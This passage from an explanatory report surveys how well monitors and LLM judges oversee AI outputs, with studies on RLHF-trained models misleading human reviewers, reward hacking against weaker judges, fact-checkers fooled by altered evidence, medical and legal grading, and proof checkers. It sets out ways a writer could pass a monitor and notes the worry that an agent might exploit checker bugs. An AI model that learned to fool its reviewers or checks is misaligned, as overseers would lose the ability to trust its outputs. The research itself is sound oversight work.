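Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this affects human reviewers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, who could consult the story, had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using their own test cases if they wished. The training rewards imitated human judgement. The story task had two versions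 of the reward, one based on verdicts about that task and one based on general preferences between chatbots' answers. The reward for programs depended on passing two simple tests, because that was roughly how people checked them.

| | Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong: before → after training | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
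| Story questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. In the first row, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance. Approval rose because the trained models' wrong outputs were more coherent and harder to fault, not because reviewers were careless. Those checking programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the models were trained than before.

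Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward for being correct. This time the outputs became more accurate, and the rate at which reviewers approved wrong ones rose much less. The arguments about the stories were often unconvincing because the training no longer rewarded persuasion. Reviewers more often answered that they were unsure, which is much better than misplaced confidence for someone who might act on a wrong answer.

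Later work casts doubt on half of these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind them and found that the reward models for the story questions judged each argument without seeing the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and could raise its reward only by making its answers sound convincing.

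Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but used the full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they trained the newer model on the shortened stories, accuracy barely rose above chance, which confirms how much the missing text mattered. But even with the shortened stories, they didn't see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell, so the choice of model or some other change also contributed to the difference.

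They didn't repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. The last of these had a milder form of the same flaw, with about 30% of its problem descriptions cut short. So nobody has shown that ordinary RLHF with complete information makes people this much easier to mislead. The story experiment is better understood as a test of training with a blind monitor. Its result fits the finding that a blind judge's feedback leads models to damage correct work, since in both cases the judge lacked the material it needed to reward accuracy.

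### Training against an LLM judge

But seeing the whole question isn't always enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard mathematics problems. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, saw each problem and solution but no reference answer. It voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The two models were about equally good at the problems at first, but the one in training soon pulled ahead.

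The reward kept rising throughout training, but the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The judge's verdicts became less accurate, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge deteriorated sooner when it compared two solutions, and faster still without step-by-step reasoning. Asking for solutions in numbered steps didn't help.

It helped to train the same model as a critic too, arguing that each solution was wrong and earning the share of the votes that the solution lost. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training with a reward based on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. The steadiness matters more than the 2 extra points, because developers who lack the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to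 stop training.

The critic was only a partial solution. The judge favoured long critiques, so the critic won almost every time unless the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. Mathematics also has definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one in subjects that don't.

Requiring several judges to approve an answer may not stop a model from learning to fool them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model on a reward that required three judges' approval. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while its true accuracy didn't change. A fourth judge that had played no part in the training also went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%, so judges apparently share many weaknesses.

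The same paper also tested a judge that had to commit to its own answer before giving a verdict. In a small audit, this judge accepted only about 1% of wrong answers. Like other methods that have the judge solve the problem first, this one works only when the judge can find the answer, and a judge overseeing a more capable model often can't.

Another option is to make the judge stricter. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes using judges without reference answers to train models on factual questions. Raising the approval threshold cut one model's wrong answers from 31% to 2%, but the models also learned to withhold answers. At a strict setting, they declined 20 to 44 of every 100 new questions whose answers they knew. A false alarm in ordinary monitoring loses one good answer, but in training it can teach the model to withhold a whole class of them. Switching judges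 might not bring these answers back, because most of the other judges rejected 61% to 88% of the right answers that any one judge rejected.

### What a writer would have to change

A person or model that sets out to pass a monitor needs only one version that gets through. How much protection a monitor gives therefore depends on what it forces the writer to change. Take the false statement that adults can safely have 8 g of paracetamol a day:

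| What the writer changes | Enough for a style check? | Enough for a content check? | Is the reader still misled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording | Yes | No | Yes |
| The claim, to a true one | Not by itself | Yes | No |
| The claim, to one that the evidence doesn't cover | Not by itself | Depends on how the monitor treats "no evidence found" | Possibly |
| The evidence | No | Yes | Yes |

A writer can pass a style check by rewording the text and leaving the dangerous dose in it, which a language model can do in seconds. Rewording doesn't help against a content check that works, so the easiest way to pass is often to correct the dose, which is the monitor's purpose.

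The remaining two routes are the worrying ones. A monitor that passes everything it can't confirm or refute will let through claims outside the available evidence, which is another reason to hold back unconfirmed claims that could do harm.

This argument assumes that the content check works as intended. An LLM that compares claims with evidence still takes the writer's prose as input, and its verdicts may shift with the phrasing, as those of many judges do. The checker that accepted "six percent" had the right evidence but didn't use it. Real content checks therefore make passing harder by less than the table implies. A developer can still repair a checker that fails to use its evidence, as Aarnes and Setty did, but no amount of training will let a style check detect a wrong number in a well-written sentence.

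### When the evidence itself is wrong

The last row of the table is the hardest to defend against, because a monitor that follows false evidence faithfully will reach a false verdict. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, measured how much damage this does. The test used 190 claims in each of four languages, nearly all of them false in English. The evidence for each was a professional fact-checker's article, minus any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah then degraded the articles in several ways and gave them to two small models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct verdicts in English was:

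| Evidence | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Intact article | 80% |
| 40% of the most relevant sentences deleted | 56% |
| Details altered in 40% of the most relevant sentences | 22% |
| Details altered in 70% of them | 17% |

Altered evidence did far more harm than missing evidence. A gap can lead a checker to answer "I don't know," but an altered detail looks like any other fact. Swapping in unrelated sentences did the least harm, probably because the models detected that the sentences were irrelevant.

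Shah counted a verdict as correct only if it was "refuted", so a checker that rejected every claim would have scored almost perfectly. The figures therefore measure something close to recall and don't measure false alarms. They also don't separate checkers that switched to "supported" from those that switched to "not enough evidence", which would be a much less harmful mistake. And once someone has edited an article so that it no longer contradicts the claim, the evidence no longer justifies "refuted". Part of the fall from 80% to 17% therefore came from the models basing their verdicts on the documents, as Shah had asked.

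A larger model might have learned enough to reject false documents, at least about well-known facts, but it would then also reject accurate ones whenever what it had learned was wrong.

A second monitor that reads the first one's reasoning may also miss the problem. Shah had two larger models grade the explanations for the verdicts. While Llama's accuracy in English fell by almost four-fifths, one grader's average score fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. The graders had the same altered articles and didn't check the claims independently, so an explanation that followed the altered evidence could look sound.

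Even with intact articles, Llama gave the correct verdict on only 18% of the Romanian claims, compared with 80% of the English ones. Translating the Romanian claims into English raised its accuracy on them to 51%. Both models are small and old, and current ones are probably better at Romanian, but they would still be unable to detect that someone had changed a detail in an otherwise credible article.

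Anyone who sets up a content check has to consider who can alter the evidence it uses. An archive that only a few people can edit is safer than the open web, where the writer of a false claim may also be able to publish support for it. Checking a second, independent source also helps, as long as the monitor can report disagreements and leave a person to find out which source is right.

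## How well do content checks work in medicine and law?

Content checks work well in medicine and law when the question is narrow, such as whether a hospital summary mentions a particular diagnosis or what date someone filed an appeal. They are much less reliable when the monitor has to decide how a guideline applies to a patient or which provision governs a dispute. In one legal examination, an LLM grader gave 88 out of 100 to a judgment that the official examiners had given 37.

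Models write convincingly in the style of doctors and lawyers, and it takes training to spot what is wrong. Even trained readers can be too trusting. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that AI-written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. The paper argues that researchers should evaluate persuasiveness and clinical correctness separately.

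Medicine and law have authoritative documents, such as treatment guidelines and statutes, that a monitor can check outputs against. But these documents contain general rules, and the outputs apply them to particular people. A monitor can confirm that a guideline recommends a drug and still fail to detect that this patient shouldn't take it.

### Twenty claims and one patient

A small study shows the difference between checking a claim and checking advice. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) had GPT-4o judge 20 separate medical claims, mostly about what drugs treat and when they are unsafe. GPT-4o agreed with three pharmacists on all 20, and OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, agreed with them on 19.

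They also invented a patient, a 23-year-old woman who takes isotretinoin for acne and thinks she might be pregnant. Isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, so the pharmacists wanted her to stop taking it immediately. GPT-4o's advice was inconsistent. Early on it told her to stop after a positive pregnancy test, but at the end it told her to stop immediately. It also understated the importance of folic acid.

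GPT-4o then fact-checked this advice and rated all 13 claims it found as true. When prompted again to look for contradictions, it missed the one about isotretinoin and suggested additions such as mental health support. The pharmacists also found no false claims, rating 13 true and three mostly true. The danger was in how urgent the advice sounded, which isn't captured by labeling claims true or false.

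Both models are old, and a newer one might well spot the contradiction. GPT-4o's fact-check took 42 seconds, while the pharmacists took 18 minutes on average, so it is tempting to rely on the model.

### Correcting answers about cancer

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested a larger system that also corrects the errors it finds. GPT-4o answers a question using medical guidelines, then checks each claim in its answer against the seven most similar guideline passages. It rewrites false claims, checks them again up to three times and puts the corrections into the answer. Details in the question also count as evidence, because no guideline contains a particular patient's age or test results.

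People with medical training checked the verdicts and compared the answers before and after correction:

| Questions | Answers | Faulty claims flagged | Sound claims left alone | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 50 | 78% | 96% | 10 | 4 |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 6 | 0 |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 100% | 5 | 2 |
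| Real cancer cases from a hospital | 40 | 46% | 99% | 20 | 3 |

The system rarely flagged a sound claim, but it missed about half of the faulty ones on questions the researchers hadn't used for tuning. The 80% hallucination detection rate in the paper's abstract comes from a different model, MedGemma, on the tuning questions. With GPT-4o, the rate was 50% on the tuning questions and between 0% and 38% on the others. Hallucinations made up at most 2% of the claims, so a few cases could change these rates a lot.

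Half of the answers about real hospital cases improved, a far larger share than in the other sets. Guidelines seldom cover such cases directly, so there was probably more to correct. However, a single medically trained scientist rated these answers, supervised by the doctor who had written the system's prompts, and independent raters might have been less generous.

Vladika and colleagues also compared their fact-checking system with a simpler method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. On a benchmark that scores answers against criteria drawn from guidelines, fact-checking raised the score of a small Llama model by 4.4 points, and self-criticism raised it by 0.8. For GPT-4o, self-criticism helped more, raising the score by 2.9 points compared with 1.1 for fact-checking. This may be because answers earn points for what they include, and checking existing claims does little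 to add missing ones. Fact-checking also used about ten times as many tokens as writing the original answer.

Medical training did not reliably make a model a better checker. MedGemma caught 83% of faulty claims, while the general model it came from caught 46%. But OpenBioLLM caught only 33%, fewer than the 61% caught by a general Llama model of the same size.

### Measuring agreement between experts

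All these figures treat human verdicts as correct, so it matters how far the humans agree with each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each verdict. Suppose two doctors agree on 85% of claims, and each calls 60% of them correct. They would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% by chance, so κ is 0.33/0.48, or 0.69. If they still agree on 85% but each calls 90% of the claims correct, chance agreement rises to 82% and κ falls to 0.17.

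The second row of the table shows a similar pattern. Four physicians independently rated the system's verdicts. All four agreed in 85% of cases, but a multi-rater version of κ was only 0.16. Vladika and colleagues call the low κ an artefact of nearly all the verdicts being right, but that is only part of the explanation. The published figures imply that when one physician objected to a verdict, any other physician also objected only about one time in five. The physicians mostly disagreed about which verdicts were wrong, so a different panel might have produced a recall quite different from 47%.

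### Letting doctors choose the facts

Experts agree more when the question is simpler. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, built a check around this idea for discharge summaries, which describe a patient's hospital stay for whoever treats them next. A senior doctor names three facts the summary must contain, such as a follow-up visit the next week to remove a small skin cancer from the patient's cheek. Ten language models then vote on whether the summary includes each fact, and vote separately on whether it contradicts the fact.

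The researchers tested this on 30 patients at Stanford. Two AI systems summarised each patient's notes, and seven physicians decided which key facts each summary included, with their majority vote as the standard. For the summaries from the system that used GPT-4o, the jury of models agreed with the physicians' majority at κ = 0.81. Individual physicians agreed with the majority of the other six at an average κ of 0.67.

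With only 30 patients, the estimates are imprecise. The jury's 15-point advantage could be anything from −1 to 29. On the other system's summaries, the jury's κ was 0.75 and its advantage was 2 points, with a range from −11 to 15. The low end of that range is slightly past the limit Grolleau and colleagues had set in advance, that the jury should be no more than 10 points worse than a physician. So the jury was probably about as good as one physician at this task, but the study doesn't establish that it was better.

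The method's main advantage is that it can detect omissions, the most common fault. When GPT-4o wrote summaries from a single prompt, they included only 48% of the key facts. A longer process that worked through the notes one by one raised this to 65%. Contradictions were less frequent but could be serious. One summary said a patient had started the blood thinner apixaban, when in fact the patient had switched to it from another one, and the next doctor would want to know the reason for the switch.

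The jury can't detect a missing fact that nobody listed. If the doctor doesn't list a pending biopsy result, the summary can omit it and still pass. The doctors in the study also chose the facts from a discharge summary that a physician had already written, an advantage they would lack in daily use.

### When physicians disagree

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies of LLM judges in healthcare. Agreement between judges and experts depended heavily on the task:

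| Task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Structured, such as checking whether documentation is complete | 0.82–0.93 |
| Partly structured | 0.64–0.79 |
| Complex clinical reasoning | 0.47–0.71 |

The studies used different measures of agreement, so the ranges are only roughly comparable. The review also gives a higher upper figure of 0.90 for some studies of diagnostic reasoning.

Physicians disagree about complex reasoning too. In HealthBench, a test involving 262 physicians, agreement between an AI judge and a physician ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, and agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. In another large test, a jury of models had an agreement score of 0.47 with clinicians, who scored 0.43 with each other. A judge can't agree closely with two physicians who disagree with each other, so their disagreement limits its average score.

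An AI judge that agrees with doctors about as often as they agree with one another could still be wrong more often than they are. Doctors disagree in some cases because the best treatment is uncertain and in others because one of them has made a mistake, and agreement scores don't show which is which. Comparing the judge with the majority of a panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it also hides legitimate minority opinions.

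Agreement is even less informative when the judge has the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it monitors, for example about a rare disease. Li and colleagues found that 36 of the 49 studies used judges from OpenAI's GPT family. Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't solve this. If three judges each err with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority errs with probability

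$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

For $p = 0.15$, this is about 6%. It rises to about 11% if the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, which is plausible for models from one family, according to the review.

None of the 49 studies examined whether judges took the patient's circumstances into account. A judge that reads advice without information on the patient's other illnesses and medicines has an easier task than a clinician and can't detect some of the most dangerous errors. Thirteen also had no human experts to check the judge.

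### Marking medical exams against a key

Expert disagreement doesn't explain every failure. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so models had to write their own answers. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked these against the official key, and medical experts also marked 743 of them.

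The judge and the experts agreed at κ = 0.65. The published totals imply that the judge accepted about 16% of the answers that experts had rejected, and rejected about 15% of those they had accepted. The experts agreed with each other much more closely, at κ = 0.92. That figure comes from a small set of questions that they all marked, after the researchers had removed one expert whose marks differed from the rest.

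To find out why, a senior physician examined cases in which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven other LLM judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Leaving out the removed expert, there were 43 such cases. These were the most common features of the answers, some of which had more than one:

| Feature of the answer | Expert rejected, judges accepted | Expert accepted, judges rejected |
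|---|---|---|
| Error in material beyond what the question asked | 14 | 0 |
| Medical term that doesn't exist | 10 | 1 |
| Real medical term with a spelling or notation error | 7 | 0 |
| Valid answer to another reading of the question | 0 | 7 |
| Less specific than the key | 4 | 3 |

The judges mostly checked whether a response contained the answer in the key. They passed responses that did, overlooking errors elsewhere, and usually rejected the rest, even when they were good answers to the question. For example, some of the original questions asked which of the listed statements was false. Without the list, a model could reasonably give a false statement of its own, but that wouldn't match the key.

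A content check should ignore a misspelling if the meaning is clear, so the judges may have been right to overlook spelling. It shouldn't ignore errors in extra material, because a patient or doctor will read the whole answer. Lasik and colleagues think clearer instructions might fix some of these failures. The 43 cases don't show how common each failure is, because the researchers selected them for disagreement.

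### Three judgments from the Polish appeal chamber

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. People who want to join it take an exam in which they have two hours to write a judgment in a sample case. In 2025 the official examiners also marked judgments by three models, as Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*. The models could search statutes and past rulings. Separately, GPT-4o marked the same judgments using the examiners' criteria and a list of the correct legal conclusions. In each cell, the examiners' mark comes first and GPT-4o's second:

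| Criterion | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment | 20 | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions | 30 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logical flow | 10 | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language | 10 | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total | 100 | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

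The pass mark was 50, so all three models failed according to the examiners but passed easily according to GPT-4o. The examiners and GPT-4o nearly agreed on the language of the two stronger models. The examiners praised it, and at first glance they found the judgments convincing. On closer reading, they found that GPT-4.1 had cited irrelevant rulings and addressed a problem that wasn't in the case, and that Claude had cited articles that don't exist.

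GPT-4o gave every judgment 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, while the examiners gave every one zero. GPT-4o was an informed monitor, with the right conclusions in its prompt, but it apparently didn't check whether each cited provision existed and applied to the facts. It also failed to rank the judgments usefully, with only five marks between its best and worst, compared with 29 for the examiners.

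The test involved one case, three judgments and a grader that is now old. The examiners also knew that models had written the judgments, which may have made them stricter. They denied that this influenced them, and it seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between zero and 28.

Checks on formal requirements went much better. Karp and colleagues had models read the facts of 101 past cases and extract details such as the filing date, the fee and whether a representative had filed the appeal. GPT-4.1 was correct about 98% of the time. Ordinary code, rather than the model, then calculated the deadline from the extracted dates. But only about 4% of the appeals were late, so the test offered few chances to miss one.

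### Real laws that no longer apply

A legal claim can cite a real provision and still be false. If a model writes that an appeal must arrive within ten days, that may be true in one country but not another, or under last year's statute but not this year's. Legal sources also have ranks, so a constitution overrides a statute, and a ruling by a higher court can change how lower courts must read a provision. A claim can therefore match a genuine legal text word for word, and so pass an entailment test, but still be wrong.

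Medical knowledge also goes out of date, but a drug has the same effect in every country. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri et al., 2026) compares the two fields. Its legal test has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts in which one act changes the other, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered from memory, with the genuine documents, and with altered versions. The researchers changed details such as dates, scope or the relation between the acts to point to a wrong answer. The prompt allowed models to disregard misleading material. The medical test used exam questions with supporting passages, which the researchers altered in similar ways.

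| Model | Law: memory | Law: true sources | Law: altered | Medicine: memory | Medicine: true sources | Medicine: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 68% | 32% | 63% | 64% | 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 20% | 67% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54% | 88% | 14% | 81% | 83% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 93% | 13% | 84% | 86% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 14% | 87% | 90% | 19% |

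False sources are a serious problem in both medicine and law, much as false certified answers were for the physics monitors. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are especially prone to trust false authority in law, but this is clearly true only of the two GPT-OSS models. Gemini did almost as badly in medicine as in law, and the four smallest of the seven models tested did worse in medicine.

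The two fields differed more clearly in how much documents helped the models. True sources raised accuracy by 21 to 36 points in law but by no more than 3 in medicine, where the models had already learned most of what the passages contained. Because a legal monitor depends on documents, it is more vulnerable to bad ones. When a fifth of the legal material was falsified, GPT-OSS 20B was right 36% of the time, compared with 54% without documents.

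These models were answering questions rather than monitoring outputs, but the same problem applies to a legal monitor, so it has to check each source's status as well as its content. Part of that check is a simple lookup. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, records which acts repeal, correct or extend others, so a program could reject a citation to a repealed act before a language model compares any text. Deciding whether a valid provision covers the dispute is harder, and all three models in the Polish exam failed at that step.

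### What to delegate

Developers can already delegate checks to monitors when the answer is definite and someone else could quickly confirm it, such as which dates and fees appear in a case file, whether a cited act is still in force, or whether a summary contains a particular diagnosis. Comparing a claim with a guideline is a useful extra check, but a monitor that misses half of the faulty claims can't replace a clinician's review.

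An expert still has to decide what matters in the case. In medicine this could take little time, since Grolleau and colleagues asked for only three facts per patient. A doctor should list these facts before reading the output, because omissions can be hard to notice in a fluent summary. The list should include anything urgent, such as the need to stop isotretinoin at once.

A lawyer could likewise list the issues and provisions a judgment has to address. GPT-4o had such a list in the Polish exam and still gave far too many marks, but it was awarding broad scores out of 20 or 30. Questions about whether the judgment applies a particular article to a particular fact, with a quotation required as proof, would be closer to those the medical jury answered well. Karp and colleagues didn't try this, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

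The test should use cases that experts have already judged. For their benchmark of AI second opinions, Bokov and colleagues had physicians rate 110 cases to calibrate the LLM judge and kept another 190 for evaluation. At least two experts should rate each case independently. Where they disagree about the right output, the monitor should send similar outputs to a person for a decision.

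## What can be checked when few people could judge the output?

If a computer can test an output, a monitor can check it even when few people could judge it. In November 2026, such a test confirmed a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Without one, a monitor has to rely on experts' answers, and capable models have begun to find mistakes in those. For some outputs, such as research proposals, there is no reliable answer to compare against, and in one test the best model did only 10 points better than a coin flip.

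### Hard to find, quick to check

Checking a result can take much less skill than finding it. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerned polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone, so no two inputs can give the same output. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which the AI model Claude Fable had helped to find:

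$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

To check the counterexample, a monitor has to confirm that the determinant is constant and that two different inputs give the same output. Algebra software shows that the determinant is always −2. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product $xy$ is −3/2, so the first line is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two lines are zero. The outputs match, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions.

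Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this an extremely quick verification. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map, because about 1,300 unwanted terms in the determinant have to cancel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement. None of these checks depends on how Fable found the map or how well anyone explained it.

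### What a proof checker guarantees

Most theorems are harder to check than a counterexample because they cover infinitely many cases. Traditionally, experts read the proof, which can take years. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that every year people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and almost all of them are wrong. When Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude, he published no paper for experts to read, only a four-page note and 175,187 files of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

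The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says where the function equals zero:

$$\text{if } \zeta(s)=0,\ \ s \notin \{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\ \text{ and }\ s \neq 1,\ \text{ then }\ \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $s$ is any complex number and $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is its real part. The negative even numbers are zeros that mathematicians already understood, and 1 is the only point where the zeta function is undefined.

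To prove a statement in Lean, someone first writes it in Lean's language, then writes a proof. Lean expands the proof into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that the chain starts from accepted axioms and that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, however well written it is.

The kernel's approval is only one part of the check. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, based on four questions:

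| Question | What could go wrong | How people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It might differ from the real hypothesis | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library |
| Does the code compile? | It might contain errors or missing parts | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does the code prove that statement? | It might prove something that only looks the same | Two programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
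| Is every step valid? | The checker might have a bug | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

The first question was easier than usual because people had written the formal statement before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the statement.

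Bugs in proof checkers matter more than they used to. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found a number of them in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this unless asked to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof assumes standard set theory, as does nearly all of mathematics.

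These checks take little time compared with reading the proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche checked the full proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and that another checker took 28 minutes. Sutherland also published the files and commands, so anyone whose computer has about 50 GB of memory can repeat the con-leche check.

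Writing the proofs used to be the laborious part of formal checking. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Formal checking is therefore becoming practical for far more of mathematics.

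### What people still have to read

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. The Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The example is false because it allows any of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

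A mistake that makes a statement false is fairly harmless because no valid proof of it exists. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse. If someone accidentally limited a theorem to numbers that are both odd and even, the theorem would be true because there are no such numbers, and the kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof.

People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it relies on. For the Riemann hypothesis, most of this material was in Mathlib, where experts had checked it. Newer subjects may require much more reading. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the more exotic groups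 there. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong list would probably have made the theorem false.

Readers also have to check that the code and the paper are about the same theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, but a reader who trusts a paper more because it has Lean code, without looking at what the code proves, is checking style.

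Even a correct proof may leave people without an explanation. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he ran the machine checks independently and found no errors. He is also writing a guide to the proof with the help of several AI models. The second draft, from 22 November, is 265 pages long and still rests on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. A monitor that only has to decide whether the theorem is true doesn't need the guide, but judging whether the guide explains the proof correctly is much harder because the proof checker's kernel doesn't check the guide.

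### From a verified result to a sentence

The same gap opens whenever a language model reports a verified result in words. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* proves which checks can close it in the simplest case, where a solver answers a yes-or-no question. Suppose the question is whether the conditions "x or y is true", "x is false" and "y is false" can all hold at once. They can't, and the solver reports that there is no solution. A model then writes the answer for the user, and a monitor can make three comparisons:

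| What the model writes | Its conclusion against the solver's verdict | Its quotation against the solver's verdict | Its conclusion against its own quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver found no solution, so none exists. | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The solver found no solution, but one exists. | Flag | **Pass** | Flag |
| The solver found a solution, so one exists. | Flag | Flag | **Pass** |

Only the first comparison detects both reversals. Checking the quotation alone would miss the reversal in the second answer, which quotes the solver accurately and then contradicts it.

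A program that can make the first comparison already has the right conclusion, so it could print that conclusion and leave the model to write only the explanation. Reversals were rare when nothing in the prompt contradicted the solver. Four of the five small models tested made none, and Llama 3.1 8B made four. But having the program print the conclusion takes almost no work and removes the risk.

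The guarantee applies only after someone has translated the question into logic. The same paper cites earlier work in which a strong model translated 38 of 150 statements perfectly. If the formula is wrong, the solver correctly answers a different question, and comparing the conclusion with the solver's verdict won't reveal the mistake. A summary is also harder to check against a theorem than against a yes-or-no verdict. Someone had to read both the code and the paper on Lech's conjecture to see that they didn't match.

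### When the only check is an expert's answer

Many scientific results have no formal proof or quick test, so a monitor compares them with an expert's answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. The researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set, so few people could judge the answers by reading them.

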